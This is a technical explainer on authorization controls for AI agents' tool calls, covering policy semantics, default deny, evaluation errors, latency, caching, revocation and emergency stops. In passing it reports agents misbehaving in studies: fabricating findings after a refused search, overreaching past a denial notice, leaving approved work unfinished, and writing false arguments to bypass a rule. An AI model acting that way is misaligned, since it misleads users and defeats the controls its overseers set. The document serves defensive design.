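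The analysis checks only the rules, not the intentions behind them. The AWS refund rule that wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500 would pass the single-policy checks, because it is neither contradictory nor redundant. A company can check an intention only by writing it in a form that the software can compare with the rules. For the payroll ban, it could write a second policy that permits only the access the ban should prevent, by allowing any agent except the payroll assistant to read payroll documents. It would never deploy this second policy, but would use the last of Torlak's analyses to prove that the two policies never allow the same request, and repeat the proof after every change. The proof covers only documents that carry the payroll label, so other agents could still read a payroll file labelled only "finance".

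## What happens when no rule matches or a rule cannot be evaluated

A ban on documents labelled "payroll" doesn't match a payroll file labelled only "finance", because the rule's condition is false. A rule can also fail to give any result, for example when it reads a label the document doesn't have. In either case, the decision point still has to allow or deny the request.

It may refuse for three reasons, and each needs a different repair:

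- Hard denial: a deny rule matched. Only the owner of that rule can make an exception.
- Implicit denial: no rule permitted the request. Whoever is responsible for the data can grant access or leave things as they are.
- Evaluation error: the decision point couldn't evaluate a rule, perhaps because an attribute was missing or had the wrong type. Somebody has to correct the rule or the data.

The agent often gets the same answer in all three cases. In NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated*, for example, a single "deny" covers both a request that no rule permitted and one that a forbid blocked. Administrators can choose the right repair only if the log keeps the reasons apart. Cedar makes this possible by returning the rules that determined the answer and, separately, the rules that raised errors:

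| What happened | Decision | Determining rules | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forbid matched | Deny | The forbid | None |
| No permit matched | Deny | None | None |
| The only relevant permit raised an error | Deny | None | The permit |
| A forbid raised an error and a permit matched | Allow | The permit | The forbid |

If an administrator reads only the rules that determined the decision, a faulty permit looks like a missing one, and they may add a second, broader permit instead of fixing the first. A faulty forbid is more dangerous because the request it should have blocked goes through and doesn't appear in a log of refusals. The log therefore needs to record errors for allowed requests too.

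### New tools, tables and agents start without access

Under default deny, agents can't access anything that no rule covers. If Dana's company connects a tool that exports supplier records, no agent can use it until somebody writes a permit. The same goes for a new table or a new agent. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, shows an agent with a search tool and a deletion tool under a policy that permits only searching. The agent can't delete anything, even though no rule mentions deletion. If the toolkit can't identify the user, it refuses every call.

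Default deny also applies when the decision point can't interpret a call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that checks tool calls against rules written in the proof language Lean. In simulated attacks, 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't determine, such as general shell commands. In *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a language model answers fixed-choice questions about each call, such as whether the tool serves the user's goal, and the system then applies fixed rules to the answers. If the model's output is invalid or incomplete, no allow rule matches and the final rule denies the call.

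Refusals also show a company what its agents are trying to do. In the system that Oswal and Cadeddu describe, when an agent attempts an action nobody has defined, the system refuses it and logs an entry for an operator, who can decide whether to define the action. The system keeps one entry per organisation and type of action, because a person who is refused reads the error and stops, but an agent may retry so often that one entry per attempt would fill the log. The entry includes the names of the call's parameters but not their values, because nobody has yet worked out which values are safe to keep.

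### A forbid that reads a missing label

Suppose the company lets finance analysts read documents but wants to close off the most sensitive ones:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { principal.role == "finance-analyst" };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"read", resource)
when { resource.sensitivity == "high" };
```

Dana's assistant requests a merger plan that arrived this morning. Nobody has classified it, so it has no `sensitivity` attribute at all. Cedar handles the request like this:

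1. The permit matches, because Dana is a finance analyst.
2. The forbid tries to read `sensitivity`, finds nothing and raises an error.
3. Cedar skips the forbid. One permit matches and no forbid does, so the answer is allow.

One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a blog post on mistakes in writing policies, describes a worse case. A forbid policy blocks connections to an administrators' endpoint unless `viaAdminNetwork` is true, but the application sets that value only for calls from the administrators' network and omits it otherwise. The forbid policy therefore raises an error for the calls it was meant to stop, and a general permit lets them in.

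Cedar skips any policy that produces an error. Its designers considered refusing every request that triggers an error but decided against it. Their documentation gives the example of an application that works well with 100 policies and then denies everything because the 101st has an error. A stricter application can read the list of errors and refuse the request itself.

This argument is much stronger for permits than for forbids, because a skipped permit at worst causes a wrong refusal, while a skipped forbid can let a banned request through. If errors led to refusal in a company where many departments write rules, one bad forbid could stop every agent. For payroll data or merger plans, such a serious outage still seems better than letting a banned request through, because people notice an outage.

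### Making a missing label safe

One remedy is to check rules before they go live. A schema lists the attributes each kind of document, user and request can have, and which of them are optional. Cedar's validator compares each policy with the schema and reports misspelled attributes, values of the wrong type, and optional attributes that a rule reads without first testing whether they exist. A policy that passes doesn't raise these errors on requests that fit the schema. But if the schema requires `sensitivity` and the document store sends a document without it, the request doesn't fit the schema, and a policy that passed can still raise an error.

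If the schema makes the label optional, the validator objects to the forbid above. The obvious correction is to add an existence test, and it's easy to add it in a way that makes things worse:

| Condition in the forbid | "low" | "high" | "restricted" | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `when { resource.sensitivity == "high" }` | Allow | Deny | Allow | Allow, with an error |
| `when { resource has sensitivity && resource.sensitivity == "high" }` | Allow | Deny | Allow | Allow, without an error |
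| `unless { resource has sensitivity && resource.sensitivity == "low" }` | Allow | Deny | Deny | Deny |

The second version passes the validator but still leaves the merger plan open. It also removes the error, which was the only sign that something was wrong. The third version refuses access unless the label is present and known to be safe, so it also refuses a label its author never thought of, such as "restricted".

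Strands Agents gives the same advice about deployment environments. A rule that permits "staging" and "dev" stays safe when the environment is missing, while a rule that denies "production" misses "Production", "prod" and "prod-us-east-1". The drawback of permitting only listed values is that every unlabelled document becomes unreadable, and on the first day that could be most of the store. The company has to label its documents before it turns on such a rule, or accept many refusals until it does.

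Validation also finds errors that ordinary use would hide. Cedar stops evaluating an "or" as soon as its first half is true. One Cloud Please shows a permit that lets people log in from the primary site or with an emergency account, but the name of the emergency attribute is misspelled. Logins from the primary site work because Cedar never reaches the misspelled half. The error appears only when somebody needs the emergency account and is refused.

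### How other systems treat faulty rules

XACML, the OASIS standard, has four possible results: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable when no rule matches, and Indeterminate when the decision point can't reach a decision. The last two distinguish an implicit denial from an error in making the decision.

The MustBePresent setting determines whether a missing label produces Indeterminate. If the policy author sets it to true for an attribute, OASIS requires the lookup to return Indeterminate when that attribute is missing. Otherwise, the lookup returns an empty set of values. A test for whether "high" is in an empty set is false, so the deny rule doesn't match and the merger plan is accessible again, this time with no error to record.

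XACML is stricter than Cedar when an outer policy set uses deny-unless-permit. Under deny-overrides, a deny rule that cannot be evaluated and a matching permit rule together give Indeterminate, which the outer set turns into a denial. Without the outer set, the result depends on the enforcement point. OASIS defines a deny-biased enforcement point, which allows a request only on Permit, and a permit-biased one, which blocks a request only on Deny and so would allow this one.

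SecureAuth's gateway skips an allow rule it cannot evaluate, but denies the call if it cannot evaluate a deny rule. This best fits default deny, since an error in either kind of rule can only reduce access. However, a deny rule that covers many tools can block more than intended. Suppose an administrator sets a rule for all tools that denies any call whose `owner` argument isn't the company's own name. Most tools have no `owner` argument, so the rule raises an error and blocks them. The gateway also refuses a call that gives the same argument twice, such as two different file paths, because the rule might check one path while the tool opens the other.

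Sankar and colleagues admit a call only if every relevant rule, including permit rules, evaluates without error. Strands Agents uses Cedar but denies the call on any evaluation error. However, its setting for errors in the developer's own code that looks up the user or their role has a "proceed" option, which lets the call run.

| System | Faulty allow rule, another allow rule matches | Faulty deny rule, an allow rule matches |
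|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Allow | Allow |
| XACML, deny-overrides | Permit | Indeterminate |
| SecureAuth | Allow | Deny, if the deny rule is higher in the list |
| Strands Agents | Deny | Deny |
| LeanGuard | Deny | Deny |

Strictness causes some refusals unrelated to policy. Sankar and colleagues' system blocked 1,702 calls on customer-service tasks, 72 of them because of faults in the code that gathers facts for the rules.

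### Settings that undo default deny

A product that supports default deny can still be configured without it. MuleSoft's *MCP Global Access Policy* describes a gateway policy in which Block rules override Allow rules. If there is at least one Allow rule, the gateway blocks everything that no Allow rule covers. If there are only Block rules, it permits everything they don't cover. An administrator who only blocks `admin_delete` and `get_secret` therefore leaves every other tool accessible, including any added later.

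In Cedar, adding a permit never narrows access, which makes policies easy to review. This design also breaks that property. If the administrator adds a first Allow rule for public files to that list, every tool disappears, because no tool's name matches the rule. Deleting the last Allow rule opens everything that isn't blocked, so somebody tidying up an old permission could widen access without realising it.

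SecureAuth's gateway denies by default, but each new organisation starts with a rule that allows everything, so that agents work from the first day. SecureAuth tells customers to edit or delete this rule when they are ready to restrict access. The rule gets harder to remove the longer it stays, because agents may come to depend on it without anybody knowing which ones, and deleting it cuts them all off at once.

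Broad permits have the same effect without any special setting. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* gives an example in which one rule lets all users view a model's results and a forbid blocks results of high sensitivity. The decision point still denies by default, but the default never applies to this tool, so only the forbid restricts access. The forbid reads the sensitivity from the arguments of the tool call, which the agent's model writes. If the tool returns only results of the sensitivity named in the call, the agent gains nothing by giving a false value. If the tool doesn't limit its results this way, the agent can write "low" and read everything.

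Deny rules are a weak point when a language model drafts the policy. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) compared drafting policies in the language Rego directly from the written requirements with a method that breaks the task into steps. In the 77 cases where both methods produced a policy, the direct method always got the default right. But where the requirements called for deny rules, its deny rules were complete in only 3 of 8 cases, compared with 7 of 8 for the stepwise method. The sample is small, but a missing deny rule does a lot of harm under a broad permit, though little under narrow ones.

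### What an agent does after a refusal

The refusal reaches the model as text, and the model decides what to do next. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access, although their credentials worked. All of them stopped and reported the notice. When the system prompt added that the owner had authorised the check, the most capable model went ahead anyway. A notice can save an honest agent some wasted calls, but it doesn't enforce the denial.

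When an enforcement point blocks a call, agents often repeat it. Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on simulated customer-service tasks. One version of the refusal said only that the call had not run. The other also named the broken rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

| | Bare refusal | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|
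| Blocked calls | 983 | 719 |
| Distinct actions refused | 620 | 526 |
| Refused actions that later met the rule and ran | 34 (5.5%) | 48 (9.1%) |
| Tasks completed | 68.9% | 70.9% |

Without enforcement, the models completed 72.7% of the tasks. The hints clearly reduced pointless repetition, but their effect on completed tasks was small enough to be due to chance. Even with hints, over 90% of refused actions never ran, though the policy would have blocked some of them whatever the agent did.

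Ma and colleagues tested 70 attack cases with three kinds of refusal. After a first denial with a structured explanation, agents finished the user's task in 50% of cases and ran into further denials in 56%. With a generic "Tool call denied", the figures were 32.5% and 70%, and with silence they were 34.9% and 77%. The generic and silent figures rest on about 40 cases each, so the difference in task completion is weak evidence. The drop in repeated denials agrees with the larger test by Sankar and colleagues.

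A refusal can also help the agent correct its call. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that returns the failed condition along with the data sources the agent should use for its arguments, so the agent can revise one call instead of restarting the task. Sankar and colleagues used software to search for a small change that would make a refused call acceptable. It found one, with a proof, for 88 of 252 calls whose arguments had caused the refusal, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these changes sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran after the tests, so nobody yet knows whether agents would use the suggestions well.

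Some tasks fail because the rules leave the agent no way forward. *NOMOS* (2026), a system that turns written policies into checks on tool calls, first produced a rule that blocked tools until the agent had authenticated the customer. This rule also blocked the two tools the agent needed for authentication, which look up a customer by email or by name and postcode. The system detected the problem and exempted both tools. In another case, a customer confirmed a flight booking, the booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently retried. The check blocked the retry because the first attempt had used up the confirmation. The agent could have asked the customer to confirm again, but it handed the task to a person.

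Agents can also leave work unfinished when they are allowed to do it. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on 300 approved and 300 denied operations. The agents carried out none of the denied operations but left 7 of the approved ones unfinished. In one case, the agent cancelled one order and then asked again about a second cancellation the user had already approved.

For someone like Dana, the worst outcome is an answer that hides the refusal. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) studied search tools that refuse because they have found nothing reliable. To the agent, this looks much the same as a refusal over permissions. They removed the relevant articles from a Wikipedia index and asked questions that the remaining articles couldn't answer. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 often said they didn't know. Claude Sonnet 5.5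 and Opus 5.5 almost never did, and answered from memory. Search-R1, a model trained to search, gave wrong answers in over 90% of cases, and in 72% of those it reported findings it had never seen.

The Claude 5.5 models could answer 39% of these questions correctly from memory because the questions concerned public facts. A model has no memory of Dana's supplier contracts, so an answer after a refused fetch would be a guess. The wording of the refusal made a difference for some models. Haiku admitted ignorance in 57% of cases when the refusal included an explanation, and in 81% when it also suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". For Sonnet and Opus, an instruction in the system prompt worked better than any wording in the refusal, but raised the rate only to 17%. The enforcement point or the application should therefore notify Dana of the refusal directly, without relying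 on the model to pass it on.

### What a refusal reveals

A specific refusal gives information to whoever is steering the agent. If the decision point returns "not permitted" for a merger plan and "not found" for a made-up title, an agent can discover which documents exist. If a rule has a numerical limit, a few attempts with different amounts reveal it. According to an OASIS draft on missing attributes, an XACML decision point may name the attribute it lacked or withhold the name for security reasons.

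Feedback did no visible harm in Ma and colleagues' test. No attack succeeded with structured or generic refusals, and about 3% succeeded with silent ones. But the attacks used fixed texts, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who adjusts each attempt based on the last refusal. A reasonable compromise is to give the agent the next permitted step and record the sensitive fact only in the log. For example, Dana's assistant can act on "Ask the document's owner for access", but "this supplier is under investigation" would reveal something that Dana may have no right to know.

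### Introducing a policy in observe mode

A company that turns on default deny before it has written the permits its agents need will break most of their work. Sankar and colleagues tested something close to this on a benchmark of attacks, using a policy that let agents read public data and the customer's own records but did not let them make changes. The policy cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but it also cut the success rate of ordinary tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where the tasks rarely needed changes, task success stayed at about 75%.

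Observe mode lets a company find missing permit rules before enforcing its policies. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two observe settings for AgentCore that are easy to confuse. One applies to a single policy and records what that policy would do while all the others stay in force. The other applies to the whole engine and stops enforcing every policy, including any existing ban on access to payroll data. The engine-wide setting suits a gateway that has no enforced rules yet, but is risky on one that already depends on them.

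AWS counts how many requests each observed policy would have decided differently. If the count stays at zero, enforcing the policy won't block current traffic. AWS tests each observed policy against the enforced ones but not against other observed ones. If a company plans to replace a broad permit with narrow ones, the narrow permits will show zero changes because the broad permit already allows everything they cover. The count therefore won't reveal any requests that will be denied once the broad permit is removed.

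A company can get the right number by observing a forbid instead:

```
forbid (principal, action, resource)
unless { /* conditions of the narrow permits, joined by || */ };
```

Removing the broad permit would block exactly those currently allowed requests that the narrow permits don't cover. The number of changed decisions is therefore the number of requests that depend on the broad permit.

A few weeks of traffic in observe mode may not include work on the year-end accounts. Since observe mode lets every request run, the company also doesn't learn how its agents will react to refusals. AWS warns that some evaluations can be incomplete and counts these separately, and an operator should check that number before trusting a zero in the other counts. SecureAuth's draft rules can't replace observe mode, because the gateway skips them and doesn't record what they would have done.

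The observe-mode log records what agents did, which may include access the policy should block. If an administrator writes a permit for every request the policy would have refused, the policy will approve existing overreach. Administrators face strong pressure to do this, because a wildcard permit quickly ends complaints, while a narrow one requires finding out who needs what. Separating implicit denials from errors helps, because administrators can then report a missing label to whoever maintains the labels instead of widening a permit to get around it.

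### What the decision point receives

Oswal and Cadeddu stress in *Five Primitives* that default deny doesn't limit how much data the enforcement point sends to the decision point. In *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (2026), they apply this to an agent that sends email. To check whether a message is going outside the company, the decision point needs only the recipient's domain, not the full address, subject line or text. But if an administrator marks the subject line as visible to policy, every later request includes it, and it ends up in a log designed to prevent deletion.

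Oswal and Cadeddu's remedy sorts each field of an action into one of three classes. Fields that identify nobody, such as the number of attachments, go to the decision point unchanged. If a policy needs an identifying field, the decision point receives a reduced form of it, such as a domain in place of an address, or a yes or no for whether a payee is on the approved list. Fields that no policy needs and fields that nobody has classified stay with the agent's software. In their own set of 19 fields, 11 are sent unchanged, 6 are sent in reduced form and 2 are withheld.

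Reducing a field safely is harder than it looks. An early version of Oswal and Cadeddu's system removed identifiers from file paths but left `patient-record-778812` intact, because it matched only path segments that were entirely numeric or in another standard identifier format. The corrected version drops the file name. The system also lets the team that runs an agent limit what the agent sends. A central administrator can tighten this limit but not loosen it, and it is off by default.

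Withholding fields can bring back the missing-label problem. Oswal and Cadeddu's system uses Cedar, so a forbid rule that reads a withheld field would raise an error, and Cedar would skip the rule. The system generates the policy schema and the field classes from the same declaration, so a policy author can see that the field isn't available before deploying the rule. A company that maintains the two separately could withhold an email's subject line from the decision point and so disable the rule meant to check it.

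## What each check costs in time

A tool call can't start until the enforcement point has a decision, so every check delays the agent. Engineers usually describe this delay, or latency, by its median and its p99, the time within which a service answers 99 of every 100 requests. Published figures for checks on agents' tool calls range from hundredths of a millisecond to more than two seconds, and much of that spread comes from differences in what each test timed.

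### The parts of the delay

When Dana's assistant fetches contract-4471, the delay has five parts: interception (which includes checking the token and building the decision input), the network round trip to the decision point, attribute lookup, rule evaluation and logging.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) times several of these parts separately, in a control layer that checks a model's proposed actions before they run. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the median delay was 12.4 ms. Fetching context took 2.1 ms of this, rule evaluation 6.8 ms, a consistency check 2.3 ms, and hashing and writing the log entry 1.2 ms. Timing started after the request arrived, so an agent on another machine would also wait for the network.

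Rule evaluation was the largest part of that total. The system used Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used open-source engine whose rules are written in Rego. Evaluation times are much shorter in benchmarks of OPA alone.

### How fast the engines are

Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar: A New Language for Expressive, Fast, Safe, and Analyzable Authorization*, compared Cedar with Rego and with OpenFGA, an open-source engine for relationship-based rules. One test used a document-sharing application with nested folders and groups. They ran 100,000 requests for each data size, first with 5 users, groups, documents and folders, and eventually with 50 of each. These are the times in microseconds (thousandths of a millisecond):

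| Engine | Median, 5 of each | Median, 50 of each | p99, 5 of each | p99, 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 4 | 5 | under 10 | under 10 |
| OpenFGA | 89 | 219 | 283 | 3,012 |
| Rego | 76 | 676 | 391 | 1,933 |

All rules and data were already in memory, and the timings exclude loading data, parsing rules and handling web requests. The table therefore shows how fast the engines evaluate rules, not how long an agent would wait.

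The test also favours Cedar somewhat. Cedar's developers ran it, and OpenFGA's in-memory store exists mainly for debugging, so nobody has tuned it for speed. Rego has no built-in support for nested membership, so its policy had to search the groups on every request. Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that Rego scales much better when the memberships are computed beforehand, although the application then has to compute them.

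A check also takes longer when the engine has more rules to evaluate. Cedar became much slower when Cutler and colleagues wrote a separate permit for each user and document that needed one. Policy slicing, which passes the engine only the rules that could apply, brought the time back to roughly 10 microseconds in the document-sharing example. AWS reported in 2023 that developers typically see latencies under 1 ms even with hundreds of policies. Evaluation usually takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the input and, because Cedar has no loops, at worst proportional to its square.

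The choice of engine will rarely determine how long an agent waits, since even the slowest median in the table is below 0.7 ms. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* reports 6.8 ms for OPA, about ten times as long, perhaps because that figure includes the call to OPA or because the rules took longer to evaluate.

### What the rest of the service adds

The work around the engine can take far longer. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) timed 1,000 checks through a cloud service and 1,000 on the local machine. The local checks avoided the network but took a median of 174 ms, compared with 53 ms for the cloud checks, because running a separate Python process added overhead. The local checks' p99 latency was 358 ms.

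*Cartograph* (2026) similarly found that calls through an MCP gateway took about 5 ms longer than direct calls in ten trials. Both kinds of call also needed about 400 ms to start the tool server and 250 ms for the opening exchange that MCP requires. Keeping the server running and the connection open would remove about 650 ms per call, so a company should do that before it compares policy engines.

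Google's permission service, Zanzibar, answers permission checks for Drive, Calendar, YouTube and other Google products (Pang, Cáceres and colleagues, 2019). In a week of live traffic in December 2018, its median latency peaked at about 3 ms and its 99th-percentile latency at about 20 ms. Zanzibar achieves these times with more than 10,000 servers and copies of its data in over 30 locations, so a company that installs an engine with the same data model shouldn't expect the same speed.

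These whole-service figures still cover different things:

| System | Date | What the clock covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kodathala | July 2026 | Rule evaluation and two database writes | 0.006–0.030 ms (range) |
| Pang and colleagues | December 2018 | Google's servers, live traffic | 3 ms (peak median) |
| *Sovereign Agentic Loops* | April 2026 | Context, rules, consistency check, log | 12.4 ms (median) |
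| *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, library | November 2026 | Interception, call within one laptop, rules, log | 39.5 ms (median) |
| *Before the Tool Call*, cloud | March 2026 | The cloud service, without the caller's network trip | 53 ms (median) |
| *Before the Tool Call*, local | March 2026 | Local evaluation, including Python process overhead | 174 ms (median) |

Kodathala compares his own figure with a 53 ms cloud lookup and reports a difference of about three orders of magnitude. However, he timed only the gateway's own work. His design places the decision point on a separate host, so an agent also waits for the network round trip.

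Scanning content can take longer than the rest of a check combined. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) reports a median of 0.035 ms for a check without plug-ins. Adding Presidio, an open-source tool that finds and masks personal data, raised the average by about 2,400 ms, while a scanner for passwords and keys added only 0.009 ms. The paper calls its test of both scanners together preliminary, and the combination ran faster than Presidio alone, which suggests that start-up effects distorted the timings. Even if Presidio actually added only a tenth as much time, it would still take thousands of times longer than the rules. So would a check that uses a language model to make a judgement, since model calls take seconds.

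### A budget for one task

Suppose a task makes 40 tool calls, one after another, and each waits for a check. With the medians from *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, the checks add:

- 40 × 39.5 ms ≈ 1.6 s with a library in the agent's process
- 40 × 91.8 ms ≈ 3.7 s with an MCP gateway

These totals are slightly too low because they use the median check time instead of the mean, which a few slow checks pull higher. But the task itself takes much longer than the checks. If the model needs 3 seconds to choose each call and the tool needs half a second to run it, 40 steps take 140 seconds. The checks then add about 1% with the library and 3% with the gateway, which few users would notice.

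Occasional slow checks are more visible. If 1% of checks are slow and they occur independently, the chance that a task meets at least one is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

so about a third of such tasks are affected. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* expects some workflows to make hundreds of calls, and with 200 calls the chance is 87%.

The effect on tasks depends on how slow the slow checks are. In the laptop test, the library's p99 latency was 68 ms, so a typical slow check added less than 50 ms. If the slowest 1% of checks took five seconds instead, a third of tasks would stall noticeably. In practice, slow checks also cluster because a busy server delays many requests at once, so fewer tasks are affected, but each of those has several slow checks.

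### Checking 200 search results

Checking takes longer when one tool call needs many decisions. Dana's document search, for example, needs about 200 checks if the results are filtered after the search. Run one after another at 39.5 ms each, these checks take about 7.9 seconds, several times as long as all the checks in the 40-call task.

A batch request sends all 200 questions together and pays for the network trip only once. Suppose each extra document adds 0.1 ms of evaluation and the service writes the whole batch to its log in one go. A query filter needs just one decision, which returns a condition for the database to apply:

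| Method | Requests to the decision point | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| One document after another | 200 | 7.9 s |
| One batch | 1 | 0.06 s |
| One query filter | 1 | 0.04 s, plus filtering in the database |

With batching, the assistant usually waits for the whole batch to finish before using any of the results. If the request fails, it gets none of the 200 answers. A query filter avoids both problems, but the log will show the filter condition rather than a decision on each document.

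Sending 200 separate requests at the same time is another option, but the search then has to wait for the slowest. If the checks are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one exceeds the p99 latency. Zanzibar has to deal with this problem because a single Google search page can need tens to hundreds of checks. When a read from its database is slow, the server sends the same read to a second machine and uses whichever answer arrives first. About 1% of reads benefit. This duplicates some work, but Zanzibar limits the duplication by waiting until the original read is already late.

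Checking rows individually can also make a list fail. Redpanda's *Manage Access Policies* explains that its agent platform checks each row separately when someone lists an agent's sessions or triggers. If the caller is allowed to see too few rows to fill a page, a long list can end in an error. An agent with narrow access is the most likely to get this error, even when its request is valid.

### Ways to make each decision faster

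Evaluating rules on the same machine as the agent removes the network trip, but it saves time only if the engine stays loaded in memory, as the 174 ms result shows. Every machine then holds a copy of the policy and the data its rules read, and a change takes full effect only once it reaches every copy. Local evaluation also loses the protection of a decision point on a separate host.

Precomputing permissions speeds up checks on nested groups. Suppose contract-4471 is open to the group "all finance", and Dana belongs to a small team several levels down. To check her membership, the service would normally go through the groups level by level, reading the database at each step. Zanzibar's Leopard index stores two lists in advance: the groups that Dana belongs to directly, and every group inside "all finance" at any depth. If the lists share a group, she is a member of "all finance". Pang and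 colleagues report a median of less than 0.15 ms for these lookups.

Leopard does this work when somebody changes a group rather than during each check, and one change can require tens of thousands of index updates. It rebuilds its main index periodically and adds recent changes on top so that checks reflect them. Without those additions, a person removed from a group would keep access until the next rebuild.

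Caching avoids repeating a decision. The cache key needs to include every fact the rules use, or the cache may return a decision made for a different request. If the key leaves out the refund amount, an approved $400 refund could let a $4,000 refund through. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests precomputing decisions for known combinations of agent, tool and scope, and discarding them whenever the delegation, the tool's definition or the context changes. That key is safe for a rule about who may use the search tool, but not for a rule about which document the agent may open.

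Agents vary their arguments constantly, so a complete cache key may seldom repeat. Even Zanzibar's caches have low hit rates. When one server passes checks to another, the receiving server finds 10% of the results in its cache, and another 12% of the checks wait for an identical check already in progress. Pang and colleagues still consider caching essential, mainly because it stops a popular group or document from overloading one database server.

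With short-lived grants, the decision point approves a set of actions once and issues a signed permission that soon expires, as with the ten-minute task limit that Silverlock proposed. The enforcement point can verify the signature locally, without a network trip for each call. But because the decision point no longer receives each call, any limit on arguments has to be written into the grant, and a limit on total calls needs a counter that all enforcement points share.

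A company could also run a light check on low-risk calls and a full one on the rest, but it would have to sort the calls correctly. *Authorization Architectures* warns that the sorting becomes a target, and that an attacker could provoke many borderline calls to use up the capacity for full checks.

### How long a revoked right can survive

Most of these methods save time by reusing an earlier decision or older data. The cost appears when somebody withdraws access. Let D be the policy propagation delay, meaning the longest time before every decision point uses a change, and let L be the lifetime of a cached decision. Suppose the legal department removes Dana's access to contract-4471 at time zero:

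1. Until time D, some decision point may still work from the old permissions. Just before D, it allows a fetch.
2. The enforcement point caches that decision and can reuse it for another L seconds.
3. The last wrongly allowed fetch can therefore start just before time D + L.

longest survival = D + L

If a change takes 5 seconds to propagate and the cache keeps decisions for 60, the old right can survive for 65 seconds. A token adds its own lifetime when the rule reads an attribute from it. If Dana moves to marketing, her assistant may have received a ten-minute token just before the login service learned of the move. That token still gives her department as finance, and an allow decision made just before it expires can stay in the cache for another minute:

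| Arrangement | Longest survival of the old right |
|---|---|
| Fresh decision for each call | 5 s |
| Decisions cached for 60 s | 5 + 60 = 65 s |
| Ten-minute grant, checked without the decision point | 5 + 600 = 605 s |
| Department in a ten-minute token, decisions cached for 60 s | 5 + 600 + 60 = 665 s |

An agent that calls every 3 seconds could make about 22 calls in 65 seconds and more than 200 in 665. Each call might return many records, so a delay that would be harmless with a person clicking through files can expose much more data with an agent.

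Reducing the cache lifetime is often worth the extra policy checks. If an agent repeats the same request every 3 seconds, a 60-second cache answers 95% of the requests and a 10-second cache answers 75%. The longest time a revoked permission can keep working falls from 65 seconds to 15.

The formula assumes that each cached decision expires at a fixed time. Some caches extend the expiry time whenever an entry is used, so a busy agent could keep using an old permission indefinitely. If a gateway and a library each have their own cache, the two cache lifetimes add up unless the library respects the gateway's original expiry time. For SecureAuth's gateway, which compiles its rules when an agent connects, L is the length of the session.

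The propagation delay remains even without a cache. Redpanda evaluates its policies on every request but warns that a saved policy "can take a short time to take effect". The formula needs a number, which an operator can get by saving a test rule that forbids a harmless call, repeating the call through every gateway, and timing how long it takes for the last gateway to refuse it.

### Zanzibar's consistency tokens

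A delay in revoking access is worse if someone adds confidential text in the meantime. If Dana keeps access to an unchanged contract for five more seconds, she can read only what she could have read before. But if the legal department removes her access and then adds confidential settlement terms, a decision point that still uses the old permissions will let her read them. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem.

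Using the latest permissions for every check would prevent it, but Zanzibar's data centres would then have to coordinate across the world each time. Instead, Zanzibar links each version of a document to a moment in the history of its permissions:

1. When somebody saves new text, the document system asks Zanzibar whether that person may edit the document. Zanzibar answers from the latest permissions.
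2. If the answer is yes, Zanzibar returns a token, which Google calls a zookie. It encodes a time later than every permission change made so far.
3. The document system stores the token with the new text.
4. When somebody wants to read that text, the document system sends the token with the check. Zanzibar may use any permissions at least as recent as the token.

In the example, the times have to fall in this order:

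time of removal < time in the token ≤ time of the permissions used for the check

Any check on the settlement terms therefore reflects Dana's removal. If the text hasn't changed for a week, its token is a week old, and Zanzibar can answer from a nearby copy of the data. Most requests are like this, so the guarantee adds little time on average. When a token is less than 10 seconds old, the nearby copy may not be recent enough, and the request may have to go to another region. Zanzibar still answers half of these requests within about 3 ms, but it answers 95% of them within 60 ms, compared with 9.5 ms for requests with older tokens.

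The token doesn't end Dana's access to the old text any sooner. It also helps only if every system that holds the text stores and sends the token. A search index that splits the contract into chunks would have to copy the token too.

SpiceDB, AuthZed's open-source engine based on Zanzibar, lets the caller choose how fresh the permissions must be on each request. The default is optimized for speed and can use data up to about 5 seconds old, according to AuthZed's *consistency is the key to performance and safety*. The caller can instead send a token or require fully up-to-date data. AuthZed's documentation on API consistency warns that using only the default can allow the new enemy problem, in which outdated permissions give someone access they should no longer have. For an agent, it seems sensible to use the default for ordinary documents and fully up-to-date data for payroll and payments.

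Fresh data alone doesn't solve the problem of permissions that change during a long task. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) points out that Zanzibar and its successors have no built-in way to handle such changes. If Dana loses access at step 20, the next check can refuse another fetch, but the assistant still has the contract it read at step 3. The software running the task would have to notice the change and decide whether to remove that text or stop the task.

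### Emergency stops

An emergency stop must take effect before caches expire. If an administrator adds a rule that forbids everything, an enforcement point with a 60-second cache may keep allowing calls for another minute. The enforcement point should read the stop setting on every request, before it checks the cache.

Oswal and Cadeddu use a mediator that reads its state at every authorisation, so a stopped agent fails on its next action even though its credential would have remained valid for minutes. This read adds time to every request, so it has to be very fast. They add that operators hesitate to use a slow stop.

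If an enforcement point reads the stop setting over the network on every call, caching decisions no longer saves a network trip. Each enforcement point can instead receive regular updates and keep the setting in memory, where reading it takes almost no time. With an update every second, agents can continue for about a second after the administrator orders a stop, provided the updates arrive. An enforcement point that stops receiving updates may not have the current setting, so it should refuse calls after missing a few updates.

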